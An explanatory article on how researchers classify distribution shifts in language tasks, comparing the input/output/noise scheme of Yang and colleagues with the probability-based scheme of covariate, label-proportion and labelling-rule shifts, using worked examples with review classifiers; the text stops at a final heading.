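# How researchers classify distribution shifts in language tasks: input changes, output changes and label noise

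## What a distribution shift is

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data people later use it on. In natural language processing, the computer processing of human language, those data are usually texts paired with answers, such as reviews marked favourable or unfavourable, or English sentences with their French translations. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, defines it as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs between training and testing. Its example is an email filter that fails to recognise spam unlike the spam its makers had collected. Models tend to do worse after such a change. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) still describes modern language models as brittle on data that differ from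 their training data.

Researchers sort distribution shifts into types partly for tidiness and partly because they hope to use the type to choose a test or remedy. Judging these classification schemes requires a little probability and some knowledge of how people build and test language models.

### Training, testing and the i.i.d. assumption

To build a program that classifies reviews, researchers start with reviews that people have already labelled. Most of these go into a training set, from which the model learns, and the rest are held back as a test set. The model's score on the test set estimates how well it will classify new reviews. According to *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), researchers made the two sets for decades by splitting one collection at random. This practice relies on the assumption that examples are "independent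 and identically distributed" (i.i.d.), which means that every example in both sets comes from the same probability distribution and that drawing one does not affect the next.

Michel (2021) explains in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* why distribution shifts matter. Let ℓ(x, y) be the loss, the penalty for the model's answer to text x when the reference answer is y. A developer would like to minimise the expected risk, E[ℓ(x, y)], which is the average loss over the distribution p. Nobody has the whole of p, so training minimises the empirical risk, (1/n) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ), which is the average loss over n examples. With enough examples, the empirical risk approaches the expected risk. But Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues point out in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) that this holds only while training and test data share a distribution. If the texts in use come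 from another distribution q, the empirical risk estimates the average loss over p rather than q, and collecting more examples from p doesn't correct this.

Scores on random splits rose quickly. Hupkes and colleagues note that scores on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks, went from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 within a year. Such gains did not necessarily carry over to data from other sources. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained T5-large, a small language model by today's standards, to label Amazon product reviews as positive, negative or neutral, then tested it on other datasets.

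| Test data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 90.94 |
| IMDb, long film reviews | 92.69 |
| Yelp, reviews of businesses | 89.25 |
| SST, single sentences from film reviews | 75.16 |
| SemEval, tweets | 49.90 |
| DynaSent, sentences picked or written to defeat models | 47.38 |

The test reviews in the first row are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same distribution as the training reviews. The other rows are out-of-distribution. On tweets, the model did only modestly better than random guessing among three labels, which would be right a third of the time. On IMDb, it did slightly better than on the in-distribution reviews, though IMDb has no neutral reviews, which probably made the task easier. A distribution shift therefore does not necessarily lower accuracy.

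### The joint distribution and its two factorings

The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of meeting a particular text x together with a particular label y. It splits into two factors in either of two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

The first way starts with the text. It uses p(x), which is how common each text is, and p(y|x), read "the probability of y given x", which is how likely each label is for a given text. The second way starts with the label. It uses p(y), which is how common each label is, and p(x|y), which is how likely each text is given that label. Michel says the second is the natural reading when the label causes the input, as an illness causes its symptoms.

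Suppose a shop has 1,000 reviews, of which 200 are negative. The word "refund" occurs in 60 of the negative reviews and 40 of the positive ones, so the chance that a review is negative and contains the word is 0.06. Starting from the text, we can calculate this by multiplying the share of reviews that contain the word (0.10) by the share of those that are negative (0.60). We can also start from the label and multiply the share of reviews that are negative (0.20) by the share of those that contain the word (0.30).

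Now a faulty batch goes on sale, and the share of negative reviews rises to half, while happy and unhappy customers each write as they did before. In the second factoring, only p(y) has changed. In the first, both p(x) and p(y|x) have changed: "refund" now occurs in 17.5% of reviews, and 86% of those are negative, up from 60%. The same event can therefore count as one change or two, depending on the factoring. It also depends on how much of the text x includes. The word "refund" alone leaves the label uncertain, so p(y|x) changes when negative reviews become more common. The full review may leave a reader in no doubt about the label both before and after, in which case p(y|x) for the full text has not changed. The named types of shift, such as covariate shift, are defined by letting one factor change while the other stays fixed.

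Michel observes that "the test distribution differs from the training distribution" is too broad a definition to be useful without some restriction. In Michel's example, every text stays the same and every label is reversed. This counts as a shift under the definition, but no model could do well on both distributions, and nobody would consider that failure a flaw in the model.

### The tasks

Six tasks recur in this research, including sentiment classification, toxicity detection and natural language inference. In sentiment classification, x is a review, a tweet or some other opinion, and y is positive, negative or, in some datasets, neutral. In toxicity detection, x is an online comment and y is whether it is abusive. In natural language inference, x is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and y is whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

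The outputs of the other three tasks are less like everyday labels. Named entity recognition marks the names in a text and gives each a type, such as person or organisation. In extractive question answering, the format *Dynabench* (2021) uses, the model receives a passage and a question and must pick out a continuous stretch of the passage as its answer. In machine translation, the output is the input sentence in another language. Several translations may be equally good, so the single "correct y" in the formulas is a simplification.

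Test builders have two common ways of creating a shift in such tasks. They use data from different sources, as Yuan and colleagues did, or they exploit a correlation between the label and an incidental feature of the text. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) gives two standard examples of such correlations. In CivilComments, a toxicity dataset, the label correlates with the demographic groups a comment mentions, and in MultiNLI, an inference dataset, negation words correlate with the label "contradiction". A model that relies on the correlation does well until it is tested on data where the correlation fails.

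### Which training data?

The phrase "the training data" was clear when a model learned from one dataset, but most language models now go through at least two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict words across a very large, general collection of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as labelled reviews, or instructions paired with good responses. Prompting can replace fine-tuning. The user describes the task in words, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model answers without any change to its parameters, the numbers that training sets.

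Hupkes and colleagues distinguish three distributions, for pretraining, training and testing, and record which of them a shift lies between. The distinction matters because medical notes may differ greatly from the film reviews in a fine-tuning set and still resemble many pages in the pretraining data. When people only prompt a model, researchers can compare the test data only with the pretraining data, which the model's makers often keep private. Across 449 papers, Hupkes and colleagues found that a growing share assumed a shift between training and test data without checking.

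Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, hold the pretrained model fixed and define the shift relative to the prompts used in fine-tuning. This makes the comparison clean but doesn't establish what the model saw in pretraining. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) is stricter. It trains a model from scratch on TinyStories, a set of machine-written stories, and then adds typos to a chosen percentage of the words. Because the original stories contain essentially no spelling mistakes, the typos are new to the model. Few real deployments allow such certainty. For prompted models, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also counts new tools, prompt styles and automated judges among the things that can shift.

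### Why text is awkward

In a table of house prices, one can check whether the values in the floor area column are larger in the new data than in the old, but text has no agreed columns to compare. Michel notes that there is no canonical way to measure how far apart two sentences are in meaning, and so no straightforward way to measure how far apart two collections of text are.

Researchers measure distribution shift indirectly. Yuan and colleagues converted every text into a vector, averaged the vectors for each dataset, and compared the averages on a scale where 100 means identical. DynaSent was closer to the Amazon reviews (57.30) than Yelp was (49.22). Yet the model trained on the Amazon reviews scored 47% on DynaSent and 89% on Yelp, so this measure does not capture how difficult a dataset is for the model.

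Instead of measuring a shift, researchers usually describe it in terms of "domains", meaning roughly bodies of text with their own topics and style. Hupkes and colleagues concede that the term has no precise definition. For machine translation, *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes a domain by its provenance, topic and genre. Plank (2016), in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, calls the term overloaded and prefers to think of a dataset as a sample from a "variety space", whose dimensions include dialect, topic, genre, the writer's age and others that nobody has identified. Her results show that a domain's name can convey little about the text. She trained a part-of-speech tagger, a program that marks words as nouns, verbs and so on, on *Wall Street Journal* text, where it reached 97.85% accuracy. Its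 accuracy was 92.26% on one sample of tweets and 67.16% on another. Although both samples came from Twitter, 28% of the words in the first were absent from the training data, compared with 52% in the second.

People cannot reliably recognise domains either. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) had 12 annotators assign genres and topics to some 9,100 English sentences, with three people judging each. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For genre, it was 0.53 on single sentences and 0.66 on passages of five sentences. For ten broad topics, it was about 0.52 in both conditions. All three annotators labelled one line from a work of fiction, "Is that all that's left?", as conversation. That is hard to call a mistake, because the sentence could belong to either genre,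 and any boundary between the two will leave ambiguous cases like it.

Several things usually change at once. IMDb and SST both consist of film reviews, but the Amazon-trained model scored 17.5 points lower on SST. IMDb's test reviews are also about twelve times as long, and SST as Yuan and colleagues used it has a neutral class that IMDb lacks. Either difference could account for much of the gap, and the accuracies alone don't show how much each contributes. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) classifies such mixed shifts by their most prominent change, which is workable but requires someone to judge which change that is. In the statistical literature, *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) likewise reports the criticism that common adaptation problems don't fit the assumption that only the inputs or only the label proportions change. Lin and colleagues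 divide a shift into observable and unobservable parts and argue that the established corrections deal only with the observable part.

### Generalising, adapting and detecting

Handling a shift can mean generalising, which is doing well on the new data without having trained on any of it, or adapting, which is using some of the new data, called target data, to adjust the model. Tamang and colleagues sort methods by their access to target data: transfer learning has labelled examples, domain adaptation has unlabelled ones, and domain generalisation has none. One method may therefore look better than another only because it had more target data or had labels for it.

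Plank objects that most work on adaptation unrealistically assumes that developers know the target domain in advance. Michel adds that a model learning a new domain can rapidly lose what it learned from the old one.

Detection, the third aim, means flagging unfamiliar inputs without changing the model. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* formally defines the task as deciding whether a new input is drawn from the training distribution p(x, y). If it is not, the system can decline to answer or pass the case to a person. However, a model can perform just as well on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones. In one of the paper's experiments, a classifier trained on SST film-review sentences was 93.8% accurate on SST and 94.4% accurate on Yelp reviews. A detector based on each text's probability under a language model separated the two sources almost perfectly, scoring 98.7 on a scale where 50 is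 chance and 100 is perfect. It would have constantly flagged reviews that the classifier handled well.

### Four ways to sort shifts

Researchers do not agree on how to classify distribution shifts. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) groups the work under dataset biases, domain generalisation and adversarial robustness, which are lines of research more than kinds of shift. Other researchers focus on the shifts themselves. Linyi Yang and colleagues (2023) separate variation in the inputs, variation in the outputs and noise in the data. Hupkes and colleagues classify shifts by which probability in the joint distribution has changed. A third approach classifies them by which features of the text have changed, as *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* does, or by what caused the change, such as the passage of time or the data collection method. Seegmiller and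 Preum instead measure how far apart two bodies of text are, whatever the type of shift.

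## Sorting shifts into input changes, output changes and data noise

The division into inputs, outputs and noise comes from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification* (2023), a survey that Linyi Yang and colleagues posted as a preprint in May. Yang, Song and colleagues presented a revised version, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing* (2023), at a conference in December. The two versions classify some shifts differently.

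In their preprint, Yang and colleagues first separate "systematic data variance" from "distorted features". Data variance is a difference between the training data and the test data. Distorted features are patterns that a model has wrongly learned to rely on. Given the sentence "I like this movie", a sentiment classifier should answer "positive" because of "like", and it will generalise badly if it relies on "movie". Yang and colleagues call data variance "model-independent" and distorted features "model-oriented". Researchers can tell without training a model that camera reviews differ from film reviews, but whether "movie" is a distorted feature depends on what a particular model has learned.

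All three classes are types of data variance. Input-level variation means the texts change while the task stays the same. For example, suppose a shop trains a sentiment classifier on book reviews and then starts selling kitchen appliances. Customers now write about handles and dishwashers rather than plots, but their reviews are still positive or negative.

Output-level variation means that the answers change. A named entity recogniser trained on news marks people, organisations and places, but a biomedical laboratory may want it to mark genes and diseases. This is a label-set change, in which the test task has classes that the training task did not have. Yang and colleagues also put machine translation under this heading when the model never saw the two languages paired in training.

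Data noise means errors in the data. CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of news text with the names marked, has some wrong tags. If an annotator marked a football club as a place, a model that correctly answers "organisation" is scored as wrong. The preprint's noise class also includes "unintended biased distributions", roughly the misleading patterns that dataset makers introduce by accident.

### The tasks, datasets and methods in the survey

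Yang and colleagues link their scheme to the literature with a table of data variance, which lists papers, methods and typical datasets for each task. In three further tables, they give each of 66 papers a "scope", such as "input variance" or "data noise". All of these tables are in the appendix of the conference version. The table below abridges the one on data variance and adds a last column showing the scope given to papers from each row in the further tables.

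| Task | Typical datasets | Methods | Scope of its papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classification | Amazon reviews, IMDb | Adversarial learning | Data noise |
| Machine translation, noisy text | WiCoPaCo, MERLIN | Invariant representations, training on adversarial examples | Data noise |
| Named entity recognition, same types | CoNLL-2003, tweets, web pages, Wikigold | Noisy supervised pretraining, calibrated confidence | Data noise |
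| Question answering | ROC Story, HotpotQA, NewsQA, SQuAD | A model that suggests questions to annotators | Compositional generalisation |
| Natural language inference | ANLI, SWAG, HANS, SNLI-hard | Data augmentation, adversarial filtering | Annotation artefacts |
| Reading comprehension | bAbI, SQuAD, CBT, CNN | Investigation of shortcuts | Annotation artefacts |
| Machine translation, gender bias | WinoMT, MuST-SHE | Gender-filtered self-training | Annotation artefacts |
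| Coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun refers to) | WinoBias, Winogender | Data augmentation | None given |
| Toxicity detection | Sexist Tweets, Abusive Tweets | Data augmentation, debiased word embeddings | None given |
| Named entity recognition, different types | MIT Movie, MIT Restaurant, OntoNotes, BioNER | Prompts, prototypes, distance measures | Output variance |
| Machine translation, new language pairs | WMT, IWSLT 2017 | Multilingual pretraining, back-translation | Output variance |

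Two of these methods show how the class of a shift can suggest a remedy. Adversarial learning, in the sentiment row, addresses a change in the texts. Developers train a second classifier to guess which domain a text came from, and train the main model to make that guess fail. The features left in the model's internal representation should then be useful in any domain. For new entity types, a language model in one of the table's papers ranks sentences made by filling a template with a candidate name and a type, such as "Aspirin is a drug entity". Adding a type then requires only a new word in the template.

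### The case for the scheme

The best argument for sorting shifts this way is that people can usually do it before measuring anything. Someone who receives a new set of reviews generally can't calculate whether p(y|x) has changed without correct labels for them, but they can see that the reviews are about a different product or that the client wants different categories. They can also often find mistakes in the existing labels by checking a small sample by hand.

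A scheme that put new wording and new classes under one heading would also hide the fact that they need different fixes. *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) explains why new classes are a separate problem. A conventional classifier assigns every text to one of the classes in its training data. If a chatbot has learned to recognise only "book flight" and "check weather" and a user asks it to play music, it will assign the request to one of those two classes. Training it on more flight bookings won't help, nor will making it better at handling unfamiliar wording.

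The tables are also useful as an index. A developer who needs to recognise new entity types can look in that row for methods to try and datasets to test them on. Yang and colleagues say they want the tables to give quick access to existing work, and an index can do that even if some papers belong under two headings. But choosing a method by class works only if the scheme puts similar problems in the same class.

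### Where the classes overlap

Similar papers can fall into different categories. A 2018 paper by Chen and Cardie classifies text across several domains, including different kinds of Amazon review, by learning features that hold in all of them. The survey lists its scope as "data noise", but lists the scope of seven other sentiment papers, five of which also use Amazon reviews, as "input variance".

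The preprint also uses biomedical and news entity types to illustrate output variation, yet it puts two papers that list both news and biomedical datasets for named entity recognition under "input variance". Under "output variance", it includes a method for recognising names that were absent from the training vocabulary. One of that method's test sets is a version of CoNLL-2003 with typos, which change the texts but not the entity types.

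Input variation is hard to find in the survey's main tables. Twelve papers have that scope, but none of them appears in the table of data variance, and two appear in the table of shortcut features. The most common scope, with 23 papers, is "annotation artefacts", which isn't the name of any of the three classes. Only four papers come under "data noise".

A deeper problem with the noise class is that it combines annotation mistakes with biased distributions, which need different remedies. Annotation mistakes can be fixed by correcting the labels, but a distribution can be biased even when every label is right. In MultiNLI, for example, negation words are correlated with the "contradiction" label. Such a correlation can occur without any wrong labels, in which case rechecking the labels would find nothing to fix.

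The preprint also cites work by Moradi and Samwald and by Náplava and colleagues as research on annotation mistakes, although both deal with misspelt or otherwise corrupted inputs. A review that says "excelent camera" and has the label "positive" contains a spelling mistake but no annotation mistake. The slip probably happened because the word "noise" is ambiguous. The preprint also gives Belinkov and Bisk's paper on translating misspelt text the scope "data noise", whereas *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) had more accurately cited it for small perturbations to the input. Misspelt reviews belong with input changes, since a developer would correct the spelling or train on misspelt text, without relabelling anything.

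The distinction between data and features is also unclear. HANS, a test set for natural language inference, appears in the preprint as an example of a different label set, of annotation artefacts and of spurious features. Each classification has some basis. HANS has two labels, while the usual training set, MultiNLI, has three. It was built to expose rules of thumb that work on existing datasets, such as assuming that two sentences with the same words must agree. A model that fails on HANS has probably learned one of those rules. Hupkes and colleagues, who sort shifts by which probability changes, place HANS under covariate shift, because its sentence pairs are unusual but the correct answer to each is what it would have been in training. HANS is not the only ambiguous case, since ten papers in the survey's table of shortcut features have "input variance", "data noise" or "annotation artefacts"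 as their scope.

The double entries could make sense if data and features are two questions to ask about every test set, rather than two categories of test set. Some evidence suggests that the questions have different answers. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) ranked question-answering models trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, in two ways. One ranking used accuracy on a dataset from another source, and the other used the loss of accuracy on questions where known shortcuts don't work. The paper compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

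| Dataset used to rank the models by accuracy | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) |
|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD, held-out questions | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

The held-out SQuAD questions involve no change of source, yet they were a much better guide to shortcut reliance than SearchQA or NaturalQuestions. One likely reason is that datasets share shortcuts. When Štefánik and colleagues trained a model on SearchQA, it lost about five times as much accuracy without the shortcuts as the same model trained on SQuAD. The study covers a single task and a handful of shortcuts, so the exact figures may not apply to others. But it suggests that knowing a test set comes from a new source is little help in predicting whether it will expose a model's use of shortcuts. Yang and colleagues were therefore right to treat these as separate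 matters, and the problem comes from classifying each paper under only one of them.

### What changed between May and December

The main text of the conference version names two kinds of variation between training and test data, input-level and output-level. It no longer includes the passage on annotation noise or the paragraph contrasting biomedical and news entity types, but the appendix still uses "data noise" as a scope.

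Compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, also moved between categories. A model that has learned "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" should understand "jump twice". The preprint classifies failures of this kind under features. The conference version discusses them in its section on data, but its appendix still lists them in the table of shortcut features. Either placement is reasonable. A researcher can confirm that "jump twice" is missing from the training data without examining any model, but the failure to work it out from the parts depends on what the model learned.

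The December text and the appendix also place two other kinds of test in different categories. The text discusses typos, grammar errors and missing words under data, while the appendix lists work on corrupted text under features. The text also presents contrast sets, which people write by making small changes to existing examples, as a source of out-of-distribution data, but the features table includes several of the papers it cites on them.

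The missing noise passage is weak evidence that the authors changed their minds, because conference papers have page limits and authors cut things they still believe. But moving a whole topic from one side of the main division to the other saves no space, and seven months is a short time for a basic category to last. The most likely explanation is that the authors had no rule for deciding such cases.

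In the December version, Yang and colleagues first formally define out-of-distribution data by a difference between the training and test distributions of labelled examples, which covers changes in both texts and labels. They then define an out-of-distribution sample as a document drawn from a markedly different distribution of documents. If a developer now wants to mark diseases in ordinary news stories, those stories would be out-of-distribution under the first definition but not the second, because only the labels have changed. Yang and colleagues note a consensus that the field has no standard definition.

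The methods raise a similar difficulty. The main text presents data variance as a typical problem for domain generalisation, but according to the appendix, the methods for tasks with shared labels rely on a few labelled examples or on unlabelled text from the target domain. Those are adaptation methods, which a developer without target data can't use. Yang and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not distinguish the generalisation literature from the adaptation literature. Combining the two weakens the link between class and method, which was one of the scheme's main attractions.

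The revision keeps one distinction, which is whether the training and test tasks share a set of labels. The appendix uses it to divide the table of data variance into "label-sharing" and "label-different" generalisation. The discussion of large language models uses it again to separate new test data with familiar labels from "open-set label shift", in which the test data include classes that were absent from training. Anyone can check whether tasks share labels by comparing two lists, whereas the boundary between noise and features has no such simple test.

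### What later surveys did with the scheme

Other researchers have cited the survey without using its classes. Štefánik and colleagues cite it only for the observation that people use "out-of-distribution performance" and "generalisation" interchangeably. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (2025) mentions work by Yang and colleagues on distribution shift in the era of large language models, most likely this survey, but introduces its own taxonomy.

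Broader surveys also organise the subject in other ways. Tamang and colleagues divide shifts into those in the features and those in the labels, which resembles the input and output classes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines three classes by which probabilities change and which stay fixed. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) is organised around practical problems, including detecting unfamiliar inputs, transferring to new tasks without examples, and hallucination. There was already no agreement in 2023, when Li, Liu and colleagues treated dataset biases, domain generalisation and adversarial robustness all as covariate shifts.

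The most useful revision concerns the output class. Costache and colleagues sort the classes a system may encounter into four groups, according to what its developers know about them and which examples they have. Ordinarily, developers have labelled training examples of a class. They may instead have examples without class labels, which they usually put in a single "background" class. They may also know that a class exists but have no examples of it, or not know that it exists at all.

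Yang and colleagues count both of the last two cases as output variation, and their appendix describes the methods for different labels as zero-shot learning. In zero-shot learning, a model assigns texts to classes it has never seen examples of, but it needs the list of classes in advance. It can find diseases in a news report once somebody has added "disease" to the list. If nobody has thought of diseases, the developer needs an open-set method, which can mark disease names as unknown without identifying what they are.

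## Sorting shifts by which probability changes

The survey by Yang and colleagues sorts shifts by description, which is partly why its classes overlap. An older scheme uses formulas, factoring the joint distribution as p(x) p(y|x) or p(y) p(x|y) and sorting shifts by which factor changes and which stays the same. In 2009, Amos Storkey described covariate shift and label-proportion shift, among other kinds, in the opening chapter of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) defined both formally in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* and added labelling-rule shift, which the book had not covered. Hupkes and colleagues later adapted the scheme to language research.

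### The formal definitions

The scheme has four main types:

- Covariate shift: p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same.
- Label-proportion shift: p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same.
- Labelling-rule shift: p(y|x) changes and p(x) stays the same.
- Full shift: p(x) and p(y|x) both change.

Storkey illustrates covariate shift with a model that predicts lung cancer risk from smoking habits. A public smoking ban may change how much people smoke, but not the risk for any given habit. A spam filter faces label-proportion shift if spam becomes a larger share of email but spam and ordinary messages are each written as they were before. Hupkes and colleagues illustrate labelling-rule shift with the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. Their examples of full shift include adapting a translation system to a new language pair.

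Moreno-Torres and colleagues add a condition about causes. They use the term covariate shift only where the input determines the label, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label-proportion shift only where the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. Language data can fit either description. If the label on a review is the customer's own star rating, the customer's opinion came first and shaped the text. If an annotator read the review and then labelled it, the text came first. The same reviews could therefore undergo different types of shift depending on who labelled them. Hupkes and colleagues avoid this by always starting from the text.

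### One word under three shifts

A simple classifier might call a film review positive if it contains the word "unpredictable" and negative otherwise. Its input x is just whether the word occurs. In the training data, 40% of reviews contain the word. Of these, 80% are positive, compared with 30% of the reviews without it. The classifier is therefore right 74% of the time (0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.70).

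Now suppose the word goes out of fashion and occurs in only 10% of reviews, while the percentages within each group stay the same. This is a covariate shift, and accuracy falls to 71% (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.70). The patterns the classifier learned still hold, but it was always less reliable on reviews without the word, and those are now more common. The share of positive reviews also falls, from 50% to 35%, although the labelling rule is the same.

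Suppose instead that the developer uses the classifier on car reviews. The word is as common as before, but only 20% of the reviews that contain it are positive, because drivers don't want an unpredictable car. This is a labelling-rule shift, and accuracy drops to 50% (0.40 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.70).

Finally, suppose a bad year for films cuts the share of positive reviews to 20%, while happy and unhappy viewers write as they did before. This is a label-proportion shift. The word still occurs in 64% of positive reviews and 16% of negative ones, so accuracy rises to 80% (0.20 × 0.64 + 0.80 × 0.84). But a review with the word is now only 50% likely to be positive, down from 80%. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that when only the class proportions change, p(x\|y) stays the same by definition, but p(y\|x) can change.

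| | Training | Word goes out of fashion | Car reviews | Bad year for films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that contain the word | 40% | 10% | 40% | 26% |
| Positive share, with the word | 80% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Positive share, without the word | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Positive share, all reviews | 50% | 35% | 26% | 20% |
| Positive reviews that contain the word | 64% | 23% | 31% | 64% |
| Negative reviews that contain the word | 16% | 3% | 43% | 16% |
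| Accuracy of the classifier | 74% | 71% | 50% | 80% |
| Accuracy of always answering "negative" | 50% | 65% | 74% | 80% |

Accuracy is a poor guide to which kind of shift has occurred. After the bad year, the classifier scores higher than it did in training, but so would a program that always answered "negative". On car reviews, that program would score 24 points higher than the classifier.

### What each type assumes

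All three changes made positive reviews rarer, so a developer who noticed only that could not tell which type of shift had occurred. The types differ in what stays the same, so naming the type means making an assumption about what did not change.

The assumption determines which part of the old data a developer can still rely on. Under covariate shift, the developer can keep the learned p(y|x). Under label-proportion shift, p(x|y) still holds and only p(y) needs replacing, which Storkey notes is easy if the developer knows the new proportions. Under labelling-rule shift, some of the old labels are misleading and the developer will probably need new ones.

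Researchers disagree about whether covariate shift calls for correction. Some recommend giving more weight to training examples from regions where test examples are common. Storkey replies that a model with the right p(y|x) gives the right prediction for each input, however common that input is. On this view, weighting helps when the model is too simple. For example, a straight line can't follow a whole curve, but it can fit the stretch where the test data lie. Storkey therefore sees weighting as a way to save computation, since a more flexible model could have fitted the whole curve.

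A method that assumes one type of shift may fail under another. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) tested six methods of estimating how common a class is in unlabelled data. They found that many methods known to work well under label-proportion shift were not necessarily reliable under other types, and that none handled every type they simulated.

Researchers often can't tell from unlabelled data which assumption holds. Suppose the developer collects new film reviews without labels and finds the word in 25.6% of them. If p(y|x) has stayed the same, 43% of the new reviews are positive. If p(x|y) has stayed the same, 20% are. The texts are consistent with both assumptions. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states more generally that, under its assumptions, data alone are not enough to distinguish covariate shift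 from label-proportion shift.

In this example, the texts could sometimes rule out one explanation. If the word's frequency fell to 10%, a shift in label proportions could not be the only cause, because the word would occur in 16% of reviews even if they were all negative. When the texts don't rule out either explanation, the developer has to know why the data changed or label some of the reviews. A few dozen labelled reviews containing the word would usually be enough, since about 80% of them would be positive in one case and 50% in the other.

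The number of changes also depends on how we factor the joint distribution, as with the shop's faulty batch. The move to car reviews changes only p(y|x) if we start from the text, but both p(y) and p(x|y) if we start from the label. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention such double changes only for completeness, saying that they are rarer and so hard that "we currently consider them impossible to solve".

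Although formulas define the types precisely, two types can describe the same event equally well. If x is the whole review and always determines the label, p(y|x) stays the same in the bad year, so the change that year is both a covariate shift and a label-proportion shift.

Researchers have studied covariate shift and label-proportion shift the most. According to *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022), they favour these shifts because holding one conditional distribution fixed makes the mathematics relatively easy. The two shifts are not necessarily the most common in practice.

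Factorizable joint shift is a broader type that includes both covariate shift and label-proportion shift. The probability of each pair of text and label is multiplied by two factors, one that depends only on the text and one that depends only on the label. If the label factor is constant, the shift is a covariate shift, and if the text factor is constant, it is a label-proportion shift. This type could describe a bad year for films in which reviewers also use the word less, but not the move to car reviews, where the word changes from a sign of praise to a sign of complaint.

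### How Hupkes and colleagues apply the scheme

Hupkes and colleagues classify experiments on five axes, one of which is the type of shift. Another is motivation, which may be practical use, comparison with human cognition, fairness, or finding out whether a model has learned the task as intended. The other three are the kind of generalisation, such as across domains or languages; the source of the shift, which may be natural or artificial; and its locus, meaning which stages of training and testing it occurs between. For example, testing a sentiment classifier on reviews of newly launched products has a practical motivation and concerns generalisation across domains. It uses natural data, and the covariate shift occurs between training and testing.

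The shift-type axis has five values. Three are covariate shift, full shift and "label shift", used here to mean a labelling-rule shift. "Multiple shifts" covers experiments that examine shifts between more than two distributions, such as one shift between pretraining and fine-tuning and another between fine-tuning and testing. "Assumed shift" covers experiments whose authors claim to test generalisation but neither check that the training and test data differ nor cite earlier work that supports the claim.

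Authors sometimes leave a shift unchecked because general knowledge of language makes it plausible. Others can't see the training data, as with BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks that its makers tested on models trained on private data. Some have the data but publish no extensive analysis of it. According to the project's website, GenBench, the researchers include this category "hopefully temporarily".

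The axis has no value for label-proportion shift. If x is only the word "unpredictable", the bad year for films would count as a full shift, as would a move to a new language. A developer would want to distinguish the two, because the bad year may require only new class proportions.

To find out how often researchers study each type, Hupkes and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing papers, for titles and abstracts that mention generalising or generalisation. One annotator classified each paper, a second checked the result, and a third settled disagreements. The review covered 619 experiments from 449 papers. The vast majority dealt with covariate shift. A relatively large number involved assumed shifts, mostly in tests of pretrained models without further training. Several examined multiple shifts. Labelling-rule and full shifts typically occurred between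 pretraining and fine-tuning. A later journal version, which GenBench cites, extends the classification to more than 700 experiments.

Covariate shift dominates partly because of how Hupkes and colleagues classified the experiments. They acknowledge that a change in the texts may also change the labelling rule, particularly when the domain changes. But if the task stays the same, they record a covariate shift unless the paper specifies otherwise. An experiment that moved a sentiment classifier from film reviews to car reviews would normally count as covariate shift, even if "unpredictable" is praise for a film and criticism of a car. The count is better evidence of what researchers meant to study than of how their data changed.

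Two collections of text rarely allow a direct comparison of p(y|x). Two sets of reviews, for example, have hardly any reviews in common word for word, so nobody can count how often the same text received each label. Hupkes and colleagues say that it is usually impossible to estimate the actual difference between two natural distributions, so they chose distinctions they considered useful.

Researchers also have a good reason to avoid testing models on labelling-rule shifts. If the same text has one label in training and another in testing, it is unclear what a model that generalises well should answer. Developers often remove the conflict by adding information to the input. They might put "film" or "car" at the start of every review, so that "unpredictable" in a film review and "unpredictable" in a car review become different inputs, each with a stable label. If the training data include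 only film reviews, the move to cars becomes a covariate shift, and if both kinds are in the training and test data, there may be no shift left. When the task changes, instructions in a prompt can remove the conflict in the same way. A sentence may be labelled negative for sentiment and positive for toxicity, but these labels do not conflict if the prompt names the task.

### Conflicting names

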